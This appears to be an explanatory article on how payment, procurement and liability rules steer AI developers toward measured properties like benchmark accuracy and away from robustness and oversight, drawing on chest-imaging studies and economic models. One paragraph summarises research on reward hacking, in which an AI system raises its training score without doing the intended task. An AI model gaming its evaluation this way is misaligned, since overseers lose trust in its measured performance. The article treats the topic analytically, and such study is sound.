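# How payment, procurement and liability rules shape what AI developers optimize

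## Who pays for an AI system, and which of its properties can they see?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually reaches the people it affects after a company builds it and sells it to an organisation such as a hospital or government department. The rules on payment and on who bears the cost of harm influence which features the company works on next. Health economics, public purchasing, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and the economics of hidden quality each cover part of this subject. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because health insurers and public health services have the oldest and most detailed rules for paying for AI. Much of it concerns software that checks medical images for disease.

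### Accuracy, throughput, robustness, oversight and safety

Accuracy is how often a system's output is right on a defined set of cases. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, recommends measuring it by false positive and false negative rates, on test cases that represent the expected conditions of use. In medical imaging the usual figures are sensitivity, the share of cases with a disease that the software flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the software does not flag. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, measured both on 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria who had also had a CT scan, which shows the chest in more detail. The tool found 70 of 91 nodules or masses (possible tumours), a sensitivity of 77%, with a specificity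 of 89%. More than half of its nodule flags were still false alarms, because most patients had no nodule. The result also depends on what counts as a case. Nodules under 6 millimetres did not count as misses, because they often do not show on an X-ray.

Throughput is how many cases a system, or a person using it, completes per unit of time or money. Measuring it takes little more than a clock, but it is harder to choose which interval to time. Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, describes a study in which AI assistance saved radiologists over three minutes on the median chest CT. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes a product that assesses a chest X-ray within 30 seconds, though patients on that diagnostic path can wait several weeks for a CT scan. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization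 in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial of 93,326 X-rays in which the software moved suspicious images up the queue on some days and not on others. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritization.

Robustness is how well performance holds on unusual cases, in new settings and after changes. The simplest measure is the gap between results at the hospital that supplied the training data and results elsewhere. Basar and colleagues found that nodule sensitivity ranged from 58% to 83% across four hospitals, though each hospital contributed only 8 to 47 nodule cases, so chance may explain part of the spread. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two research models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one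 model's sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to below 1%. The model still scored a patient with oedema above a patient without it more than 82% of the time, but its cut-off for raising a flag no longer worked. A developer could therefore truthfully publish a good ranking score for a tool that misses nearly every case. Switching to a newer model may not solve the problem, because *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that losses depended more on which two datasets were used than on the network's design.

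Human oversight is a person's real ability to notice, question and stop a system's errors. *Article 14*, the European Commission's annotated text of the oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, lists what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do: understand its limits, interpret and override its output, halt the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't specify how well the overseer must do these things. One could measure oversight by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many the staff catch at their normal workload.

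An AI tool is safe if it rarely causes harm in actual use and any harm it does cause is minor. Accuracy, robustness and oversight all contribute to safety, but none guarantees it. An accurate tool may do more harm than a mediocre one if radiologists catch the mediocre tool's mistakes but have stopped checking the accurate one. The natural measure of safety is the number of harmful events per 100,000 patients, graded by severity and compared with similar care without the tool.

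### From developer to patient

A purchasing organisation, a user and a payer stand between the company that builds an AI system and the person it may hurt. An English programme shows how separate these roles can be. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, put £21 million into AI for chest diagnostics at 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Network panels chose the product, and the trusts in each network had to use it. Radiologists and other clinical staff worked with it, and public money paid for it. The patients, who would suffer from a missed tumour, had no part in the choice. Four networks planned to inform patients through posters, leaflets or local media, and two had no plans to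 inform them. No formal rule required the networks to do so.

In the United States, who pays for an AI system can depend on whether the patient is an inpatient or an outpatient. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, generally pays a hospital one sum for an inpatient stay. According to MedPAC (2025), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, this sum usually includes any software, so the hospital bears the software's cost. For some outpatient software, Medicare pays a separate fee, and the same hospital can earn money by using it. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, count this separation of users from payers among the pressures that shape how vendors set prices.

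Each party sees different information about the product. The developer has the test results, the purchaser reads the tender documents, the radiologist sees outputs one case at a time, and the insurer sees a count of claims. Patients know what happened to them, but generally not what the software contributed.

### Reimbursement, procurement and liability

Money reaches or leaves the developer through three channels. The first is reimbursement, an insurer's payment for a service a clinician has provided. In the US, a medical AI product first needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The insurer then decides whether to cover, or pay for, that type of service. A billing code identifies the service on the claim, and each code has a price. MedPAC's *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024) lists hospital outpatient rates for that year from $58 for software that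 examines images of the retina to $997 for an analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. MedPAC warns that paying separately for software in this way can lead to overuse.

Coverage can decide whether a company survives. Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024), in *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI*, recall Pear Therapeutics, a developer of therapeutic software that had regulatory approvals and ample evidence of better patient outcomes, and went bankrupt in 2023 for lack of reimbursement. (Abramoff has a stake in the argument, being affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the retinal software.)

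In procurement, an organisation buys under its own rules, usually by writing a specification, scoring bids against it and signing a contract with the winner. In the English programme, suppliers first had to show that they met national requirements on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Each network then received between four and nine bids and scored them on criteria such as clinical effectiveness, cost, and environmental and social impact. Some panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that they doubted they could tell the bids apart, and several complained of too much paperwork, some of it excessively technical. Between them, the ten networks chose two of the 16 suppliers that bid. This kind of selection gives developers good reason to care about whatever affects a panel's score.

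Liability determines who pays after harm. A company pays under negligence if its insufficient care caused the harm, and under strict liability if its product caused the harm, however careful the company was. Liability is the only one of the three channels that lets the injured person make a claim directly against the developer.

### What a buyer can learn, and what it can prove

Economists sort products by when the buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before purchase, but has to use an experience good to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use. Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. After a repair, a car's owner can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. This gap in knowledge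 appears to affect what people receive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations.

A hospital can inspect diagnostic software's price and screens before buying it. False alarms become apparent in use, when a radiologist checks the flagged spot and finds nothing, but a missed cancer gives no such signal. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed lung malignancies. Without such a search, a hospital may not learn of a missed cancer for years, if ever, and someone must then re-examine the old image to determine whether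 the tumour was visible.

Quality is observable if buyer and seller can both see it, and verifiable if one of them can prove it to a court or an auditor, so that a contract can depend on it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) builds a model on this distinction, with private prisons as the main example. A contractor puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The first saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*; the second adds a benefit *β(i)*, net of its running costs. Both sides can observe these efforts and their effects, but neither can prove them to outsiders. Cost-cutting is socially optimal where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, the point at which the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the damage to quality, equals the cost of that effort. The contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so it cuts costs further,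 until *c′(e) = 1*. To earn anything from a quality improvement, it must negotiate a new payment. If the two sides split the gain evenly, it invests only until *½β′(i) = 1*, which is too little.

The model assumes that buyer and contractor cannot easily leave each other. A hospital that has spent months connecting a tool to its imaging systems is in a similar position. A radiologist may notice that the tool does badly on images from portable machines, and the developer may know this too, but the hospital cannot enforce better performance under a contract that promises only certified software and reliable uptime.

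Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe two remedies for dishonest selling of credence goods. The customer can verify the input, as when a car owner asks the mechanic to hand over the replaced part, or the seller can be liable for the result. In their model, either remedy is enough to keep sellers honest if customers are alike and it is costly to get a diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another. Both remedies are partly available for AI systems, more so for some properties than for others.

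| Property | Visible before purchase | Learned through use | Perhaps never learned | Open to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score on a test set | False alarms | Misses that nobody re-examines | Score on a test set both sides accept |
| Throughput | Processing time in a demonstration | Reading times and backlog | Very little | Time stamps in the system's logs |
| Robustness | Results from other hospitals, if the developer has them | Poor results at the buyer's own site, if someone audits | Behaviour on rare cases and after future changes | Results in the settings somebody has tested |
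| Human oversight | The screen, its controls and its warnings | How often staff override the tool | Whether staff would catch the next serious error | A stop button or a training log, but hardly attention |

Of the four properties, throughput is closest to a search property, which buyers can check before purchase, and oversight is closest to a credence property, which they may be unable to judge even after use. Accuracy is easier to prove than robustness, but only for the cases in the test set, and even the right answers for those cases can rest on judgement. In Basar and colleagues' study, a panel of doctors decided which abnormalities an X-ray could reasonably show. Safety in use is harder to establish than any of the four because it requires counting harms, many of which nobody traces to the software.

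### One engineering budget under three rules

Suppose a company sells a tool that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. It can spend next year's engineering budget on one of four improvements that cost the same: a higher benchmark score, faster reading, better performance at unfamiliar hospitals, or a review screen that helps radiologists catch the tool's errors. The figures below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

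Under a per-scan fee, the company earns $2 on each of a million scans a year. Faster reading lets hospitals with a backlog process 10% more scans. A better benchmark score adds 3% by attracting new customers, and better performance at unfamiliar hospitals adds 2% by keeping a few customers from leaving. The review screen slows radiologists down, which reduces scans by 2%.

In the tender, five equally placed firms compete for a contract worth $3 million in profit, so each starts with a 20% chance. The benchmark score adds ten percentage points to that chance, speed adds five, and an attractive screen adds two. Performance at unfamiliar hospitals adds nothing because the panel cannot see it.

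Under strict liability, each successful claim costs the company $200,000. The benchmark work prevents 10 harmful misses a year, the work on unfamiliar hospitals prevents 60, and the review screen prevents 40. One in ten harmed patients discovers the miss and proves that the tool caused the harm.

| Use of the budget | Per-scan fee | Tender | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | +$60,000 | +$300,000 | +$200,000 |
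| Speed | +$200,000 | +$150,000 | $0 |
| Unfamiliar hospitals | +$40,000 | $0 | +$1,200,000 |
| Review screen | −$40,000 | +$60,000 | +$800,000 |

Each rule favours a different project. The fee favours speed, but only where reading time limits how many patients are seen. If the number of referrals fixes the number of X-rays, a faster tool brings in no extra fees. The tender favours the benchmark score, but this depends on how the panel gathers its evidence. If the panel ran its own past X-rays through every bidder's software, and good results added 15 percentage points to the chance of winning, improving performance at unfamiliar hospitals would be worth $450,000 and would be the developer's first priority. English trusts did test tools on past images, but they did so during installation, after they had chosen a supplier.

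Money for the review screen can also go to a feature that appeals to buyers but does little to help catch errors. Many tools display a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the output, which looks persuasive in a demonstration. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps added almost nothing to the model's own confidence as a warning of error. At the Hanoi hospitals, 57% of one model's flags were false. Keeping only the half in which the model was most confident reduced that to 42%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest reduced it to 50%. No radiologists took part in that comparison, so it does not show how they would use either display, but a plain confidence figure seems a better use of the budget, though it is less impressive in a demonstration.

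The liability column is based on the assumption that one harmed patient in ten can prove the cause. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to discover the miss and link it to the tool. A company that earns the per-scan fee and also faces strict liability would do best to work on the tool's performance at unfamiliar hospitals if more than about one harmed patient in 75 can prove the cause, and on speed if fewer can.

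## Why does rewarding a measured property weaken the unmeasured ones?

The company in the budget example could afford only one project, so it chose the one that paid the most. Most developers can divide their effort among several projects. A bonus for accuracy then reduces work on robustness only if working on one makes it harder to work on the other, for example because the same engineers do both. Economists call the resulting loss of effort on unmeasured tasks the multitasking problem.

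### Two tasks, one of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with a dispute over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the model, a principal pays an agent to do two tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each, *t₁* and *t₂*, at a cost *C(t₁, t₂)*. The principal can measure only the first task, with some error, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus *α* per measured unit. The agent works on the first task until the cost of one more unit of effort, *C₁*, equals *α*, and on the second until the corresponding cost, *C₂*, equals zero. The second condition reflects an assumption that people enjoy work up to a point and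 so do some without a bonus.

Now raise *α* slightly. Both conditions must still hold, and solving them together gives the change in unmeasured effort:

*dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)*

The denominator is positive whenever costs rise at an increasing rate (strict convexity), so the sign of the fraction depends on *C₁₂*, the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other. If *C₁₂* is positive, a larger bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

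The best bonus takes this loss into account:

*α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]*

*B₁* and *B₂* are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the principal. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus further if the measure is noisy (*σ²*) and the agent dislikes risk (*r*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer chooses accuracy effort *a* and robustness effort *s*, at a cost of *½(a² + s²) + 0.5as*. The last term means that more of either effort raises the cost of adding to the other. The buyer gains *a + 1.5s*. It pays a bonus of *b* per unit of *a* but can't measure *s*. The developer still earns 0.6 per unit of *s* through its reputation with other customers. Its best choices satisfy *a + 0.5s = b* and *s + 0.5a = 0.6*, so *a = 4b/3 − 0.4* and *s = 0.8 − 2b/3*. For bonuses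 below 0.3, the formula for *a* would be negative, so the developer does no accuracy work and sets *s* at 0.6.

Total surplus is the buyer's gain minus the developer's cost. It excludes the bonus and the reputation earnings because they only move money from one party to another.

| Bonus | Accuracy effort | Robustness effort | Buyer's gain | Developer's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
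| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Ideal efforts | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The buyer's best bonus for accuracy is 0.55, although accuracy is worth 1. Each unit of effort on accuracy displaces half a unit of effort on robustness. Robustness is worth 1.5, and reputation leaves 0.9 of that unrewarded, so the buyer should deduct half of 0.9, or 0.45, from the full price. Any bonus above 0.8, including the full value of 1, is worse than no bonus.

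Even the best bonus adds only 0.04 to the surplus. A stronger reputation effect would add far more. If the developer earned 0.9 per unit of robustness instead of 0.6, the best bonus would be 0.70 and the surplus 0.99. A weak bonus is useful only if something else, such as reputation, motivates the unmeasured work. With no reputation effect, the developer would do no robustness work whatever the bonus, and the buyer might as well pay the full 1 for accuracy.

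The result reverses if the efforts complement each other. If the last cost term is *−0.5as*, robustness effort becomes *0.8 + 2b/3*, which rises with the bonus. The best bonus is then 1.45, more than accuracy is worth, because paying for accuracy also produces some robustness. AI development probably includes both cases. Labelled images from many hospitals may improve both the benchmark score and performance at unfamiliar sites, whereas tuning a model to one benchmark takes weeks away from other work. A developer may well begin with the first kind of work and turn to the second when the easy gains run out.

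Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A home contractor can divide his time freely between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and working carefully, which she can't. The job is worthless without some care. With any bonus for punctuality, he would spend all his time on meeting the schedule, so the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if he doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why penalties and bonuses for timing are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home remodelling.

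The equivalent for AI would be a flat licence fee with no accuracy bonus. This would remove the distortion, but the result that favours paying no bonus also assumes an agent who will do some work without extra pay and divide it as the principal asks. A company with investors may not meet these conditions, because it always has other uses for its engineers.

The same paper suggests two remedies that do not involve the bonus. The principal can restrict the agent's other activities or divide the work, so that one agent does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a roughly fixed wage. A hospital network could pay a developer by accuracy and pay a separate firm a flat fee to look for failures on unusual cases. The second firm could find the failures, but the developer would still have to repair them.

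### A score that rewards the wrong work

A measure with no random error can still reward the wrong actions. George Baker studied this problem in a 1992 model that Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as closely related to their own. The agent can see which actions raise the score in which circumstances, but the principal sees only the total score. The agent therefore does whatever raises the score most, which may not be what the principal values most. Baker concludes that incentives should be weaker than standard theory would suggest, even if the agent is not averse to risk.

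In a simple example, one unit of work on ordinary X-rays adds 1 point to a benchmark score and is worth 1 to patients. One unit of work on images from portable machines is worth 2 but adds only 0.2 points, because the test set contains few of them. Each kind of work costs half the square of the effort, and doing more of one does not raise the cost of the other. The bonus per point that maximizes surplus, meaning the value to patients minus the cost of the work, is 1.35, and it produces a surplus of 0.94. If the buyer could pay for each kind of work at its true value, the surplus would be 2.5.

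A third activity, tuning the model to images from the public test set, would raise the score by 1 point per unit but be worth nothing. Adding it lowers the best bonus to 0.69 and the surplus to 0.48, because part of every payment then buys useless work.

The buyer needs a test set on which each kind of work earns points in proportion to its value. A larger test set from the same source would not help, since the score was already precise. Frequent releases make a proportionate test set harder to maintain, because the developer learns from each one which changes raise a public score. The score therefore becomes a worse guide the longer it is used. A buyer can slow this by keeping its test images secret and replacing them.

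Recent theoretical work applies the same ideas to the relationship between a developer and the AI system it trains. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on Holmstrom, Milgrom and Baker, with the designer as principal and the system as agent. Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing the intended task. The paper analyses it as an equilibrium, a stable result of optimising against a limited evaluation. It also notes that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent, which is an advantage over ordinary employment. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies systems that combine several models' outputs. It compares how one dimension of an output constrains another to how tasks compete or complement each other in the multitasking model.

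The two levels could reinforce each other, though neither paper is about insurers or hospitals. If a payer rewards a benchmark score, the developer has a reason to train the model on something close to that score, and the model then does worse on whatever the score leaves out.

### Good products that buyers cannot recognise

So far the developer has chosen the quality of one product. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took quality as given and asked which products reach the market. In his example, used-car owners know the quality of their own cars, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that. Buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale.

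At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality for sale is *p/2*. Buyers value a car of that quality at *¾p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no one trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. With full information, all the cars could be sold, for an average gain of half a unit each.

The market would not collapse if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, or if a licensing rule removed every car with a quality below 1. With those cars gone, all the remaining owners would sell at a price of 2, and a buyer would get a car worth 2.25 to her on average.

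Someone who sells a used car gives it up, but a software developer can supply another hospital at little extra cost, so it has no reason to withdraw a good product that already exists. Quality suffers earlier, when the company decides whether to pay for robustness that no buyer will recognise. Akerlof also describes this incentive, in which buyers judge all sellers by an average and most of the return on one seller's good quality goes to the group. A hospital that has a bad experience with one chest X-ray tool may distrust the next company's tool, and a company that spends heavily on rare cases improves its competitors' reputations as well as its own.

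Repeated purchases reduce the problem if buyers can judge what they used last time. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a user study that simulates a lemons market, in which people choose whether to use AI systems of high or low quality. The researchers varied how much participants could learn in advance. Without disclosure, participants had to learn about quality from repeated trials. With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy label, and the accompanying model assumes they use it to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The paper argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably identify the bad systems.

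Suppose that half of all systems are bad and that a warning label appears on 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. A system without a warning then has an 80% chance of being good, up from 50%. But buyers learn only about accuracy from an accuracy label. The label helps a robust product sell only if robust products also tend to be accurate, and by the multitasking argument it may draw developers' effort away from robustness. Guarantees and brand names, which Akerlof lists among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, can cover more than one property.

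### The price of a good reputation

A brand name protects buyers only if its owner would lose money by cheating them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much the owner must stand to lose. They assumed that courts don't enforce promises about quality and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that buyers know production costs and talk freely to each other, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of high-quality goods.

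Even these buyers won't get high quality at an ordinary competitive price. A firm whose price only just covers the cost of good work makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing if they stop. It will therefore sell poor work at the price of good work for a one-time gain. To prevent this, customers must pay a premium large enough that future premiums are worth more to the firm than that gain.

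Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived a formula for the premium. Let *c(q)* be the cost of the promised quality and *c(q₀)* the cost of the lowest quality that the law allows. A firm that keeps its promise forever earns *p − c(q)* in each period, which is worth *(1 + r)/r* times that amount today at an interest rate of *r*. A firm that cheats earns *p − c(q₀)* once. Honesty pays if the price is at least

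*p = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]*

Suppose a robust tool costs $100,000 a year to supply to a hospital and a minimal one costs $60,000. With 10% annual interest and prompt detection, the premium is $4,000 a year. If the hospital renews every five years and learns nothing in between, interest over the period is 61%, and the premium rises to about $24,000 a year.

The formula assumes that customers learn the product's quality after one period. Shapiro also considers products whose quality may stay hidden after use, such as safety features. If customers discover the quality in any period with probability *d*, the formula uses *r/d* in place of *r*. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, the hospital in the example would have to pay a premium of $80,000, for a total price of $180,000. Many buyers would rather have the minimal tool at $60,000. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the premium can exceed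 what the better product is worth to customers, in which case nobody makes it. The premium needed to sustain quality is therefore small for a property like throughput, which a hospital can check within weeks, and very large for performance on rare cases.

Faster detection would lower the premium, and so would a higher legal minimum, which leaves the firm less to gain by cheating. If the cheapest permitted tool cost $80,000 instead of $60,000, the premium would fall by half.

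In Shapiro's model, a new firm must also pay to build its reputation, by selling good work at the price of poor work until customers have seen it. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), describes the later premium as compensation for this investment. An AI start-up with a robust product would lose $40,000 per hospital in its first year even if hospitals noticed the benefits promptly, and would keep losing money for much longer if the benefits were hard to see.

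Subscriptions and updates change these results in AI markets. A subscription creates the repeated sales that reputation needs, since a dissatisfied hospital can stop paying. Updates weaken reputation, because last year's record describes last year's software. If the vendor updates monthly, a hospital that processes 50,000 X-rays a year sees only about 4,000 under each version, which may be too few to reveal a change in rare errors. Reputation also falls short when a product never changes. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that when sellers set quality once and for all, it settles below the level that fully informed buyers would get, because reputation rewards good work only after a delay.

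The number of sellers also matters. A firm with few competitors may charge well above cost, so it has more to lose from a scandal. But its customers also have fewer alternatives, and switching suppliers may take months of work. If they stay after a failure, the high price no longer gives the firm a reason to be honest.

Reputation also fails if a firm has no future. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can secure quality in the last period, or in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date prevents this, though some customers will still buy in what turns out to be the last period. An AI company that is about to run out of money may know that date when its customers don't.

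Price competition can destroy the premium, but in Klein and Leffler's model it survives because sensible customers refuse any price so low that the firm would gain by cheating. Firms then compete for customers by spending on things they can't resell, such as a custom-fitted shop or advertising, until the extra profit is gone. These investments work as collateral because the firm loses them if it cheats. Regulatory clearance for a chest X-ray tool might work the same way if no other company could take it over. General-purpose computing equipment would not, because its owner could sell it or use it for something else. A purchasing office that must accept the lowest bid cannot refuse an offer for being too cheap, so it cannot pay for quality in this way.

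### Cost cuts that break no promise

Klein and Leffler left the courts out of their model. In the prison model by Hart and colleagues, a contract secures basic service, but the contractor still cuts costs too far in matters the contract doesn't cover. In the published model, the cost cuts themselves lower quality, whereas in the multitasking problem, effort on one task makes effort on another harder.

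The alternative in the model is a public employee who needs the government's approval for any change. She has to bargain over the saving minus the damage, so she takes both into account. But she receives at most half of the net gain, and less if the government can carry out her idea without her, so she does too little to cut costs or improve quality.

Which arrangement is better depends on how much the cost cuts damage quality. Suppose, ignoring quality improvements, that effort *e* saves *4√e* and lowers quality by *d* per unit of effort. The contractor chooses *e = 4* whatever *d* is. If *d* is 0.25, the contractor produces a net gain of 3.0 and an irreplaceable employee produces 2.6. If *d* is 0.5, the figures are 2.0 and 2.2. The contractor is better when *d* is below about 0.41. In the full model, contractors always have lower costs, but their quality may be higher or lower because they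 also have stronger reasons than employees to look for ways to improve quality.

The evidence from prisons is suggestive but limited. Hart and colleagues cite a Tennessee comparison in which a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. Differences in reporting may explain part of the gap, and the state judged all three prisons to be high quality. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but they mostly required written policies and staff to carry them out, and included little about the quality of the guards. For weapons, Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers, because a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation matters a great deal.

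AI systems could resemble either case. A hospital that can specify the important properties and test for them is in the position of the weapons buyer. A developer with many customers also has a stronger reason to improve quality than the contractor in the paper's model, which must sell each improvement to a single government. If customers can judge quality and change suppliers easily, the developer loses sales when its cost cuts lower quality, and the excessive cutting disappears. The paper calls the assumption that customers can judge quality plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care.

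The model's main practical lesson for AI is about updates, because its results depend so much on who may approve a change. A vendor might replace its AI system with a smaller one that costs less to run, performs equally well on common cases and misses more of the rare ones. If the smaller system still meets the terms of the contract, the hospital has no claim. A clause requiring the hospital's consent to each update would force the vendor to bargain over the additional missed cases as well as the savings. But the model assumes that both sides can see the loss of quality, and a hospital that cannot see it would probably consent.

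## Do buyers' rules change what inventors build?

Models of hidden quality predict that developers will build what buyers pay for, but not how strongly they will respond. Past purchasing programmes give some idea, because a few abruptly changed their rules for one kind of product and not for others, which lets researchers compare inventions of the two kinds. A generous buyer may increase the amount of invention by offering more money. The buyer's terms may also change which properties inventors try to improve. Using payment rules to make AI safer depends mainly on this second effect, which is harder to measure.

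### Artificial limbs in two wars

The most detailed evidence on the direction of invention concerns artificial limbs. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, compared patents from the US Civil War and the First World War. Both wars suddenly created a large market for limbs. About 35,000 amputees survived on the Union side of the Civil War, and an estimated 300,000 worldwide survived the First World War. But governments bought limbs on different terms in the two wars.

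During the Civil War, a board of physicians decided which limbs were "serviceable", and each Union veteran chose a maker from the approved list. In the later years of the war, the government paid $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and makers of most models could not charge the veteran extra. One leading manufacturer told the government that a leg cost him $150 to make. By the First World War, military doctors made the choice for veterans. American soldiers went through months of compulsory rehabilitation with standard-issue limbs, and officials wanted them back in paid work. The exact terms of the limb contracts from that war are unknown, but the most common US government contract at the time was cost-plus, which reimburses the maker's costs and adds a profit.

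A low fixed price favours cost-cutting over other improvements. In a hypothetical example, a maker sells 1,000 artificial legs at $75 each and spends $70 on each one. A design that costs $2 less to make adds $2,000 to its profit, while a more comfortable design that attracts 10% more customers adds only $500. At a price of $100, the comfortable design would add $3,000, more than the cheaper one. Under a cost-plus contract, the cheaper design may add nothing, because the payment falls with the cost.

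To find out what inventors worked on, Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents and recorded which traits each one emphasised. They trained a machine-learning model on these readings and applied it to 745,558 medical and mechanical patents from 1840 to 1940, 814 of them for prosthetics. Relative to other types of patent, prosthetic patenting rose to about 3.4 times its pre-war level in the Civil War and twice its pre-war level in the First World War. The number of American artificial-limb makers grew from five in 1859 to at least 17 in 1865.

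The direction of change differed by war. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of prosthetic patents that emphasised each trait. Adjustability here means that a factory can make uniform limbs and fit them to the wearer later.

| Trait | Civil War, US patents | First World War, US patents | First World War, British patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | +15 | +8 | +3 |
| Simple construction | +24 | +4 | +23 |
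| Adjustability | +17 | +10 | +12 |
| Comfort | +15 | −12 | −23 |
| Attachments for work | +5 | +7 | +11 |

The first three traits all make production cheaper. On average, 16% of prosthetic patents emphasised each of them before the Civil War, and that share more than doubled during it. The increase is almost unchanged after subtracting the change in comparable patents for other products. The American increase in the First World War was much smaller, and the same adjustment halves it. A comparison within the Civil War also suggests that the price influenced inventors. The government's payment covered about three-quarters of the pre-war cost of a leg but only two-thirds of the cost of an arm, and patents for arms shifted further towards cutting costs.

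Despite the low price, inventors gave more attention to comfort in the Civil War, when wearers chose their own limbs. They gave it less in the First World War, when doctors chose. Those doctors put employment ahead of comfort and had patients toughen their stumps by pounding them on a firm surface. Inventors turned to attachments for jobs such as welding and woodwork, although the American increase is only marginally significant. Inventors seem to have served whoever chose the limb. But a wearer notices an uncomfortable leg within days, so we can't tell from this case whether free choice would also protect a quality that users don't notice.

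Clemens and Rogers acknowledge that the Civil War and the First World War, half a century apart, differed in much besides their purchasing terms. Emphasis on simple construction rose almost as much in Britain during the First World War as it had in America during the Civil War. The British figures are weaker evidence because they come from keyword searches and have no comparison group, but they are a reason not to credit the whole Civil War shift to low prices. It looks unlikely that the shift occurred because artificial limbs were a young technology whose costs were about to fall anyway. The leading pre-war maker held patents going back to 1846, and interest in production methods had changed only gradually during the 1850s.

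Patents also record what inventors emphasised, which may not reflect how well the artificial limbs worked. When the government later let Union veterans choose between a replacement and cash, the overwhelming majority took the cash.

### Vaccines, Medicare and the amount of invention

The evidence on vaccines is mostly about the amount of research. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three US policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that shielded the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in full. All three policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing products. Finkelstein compared new clinical trials for the six affected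 vaccine groups with trials for 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999.

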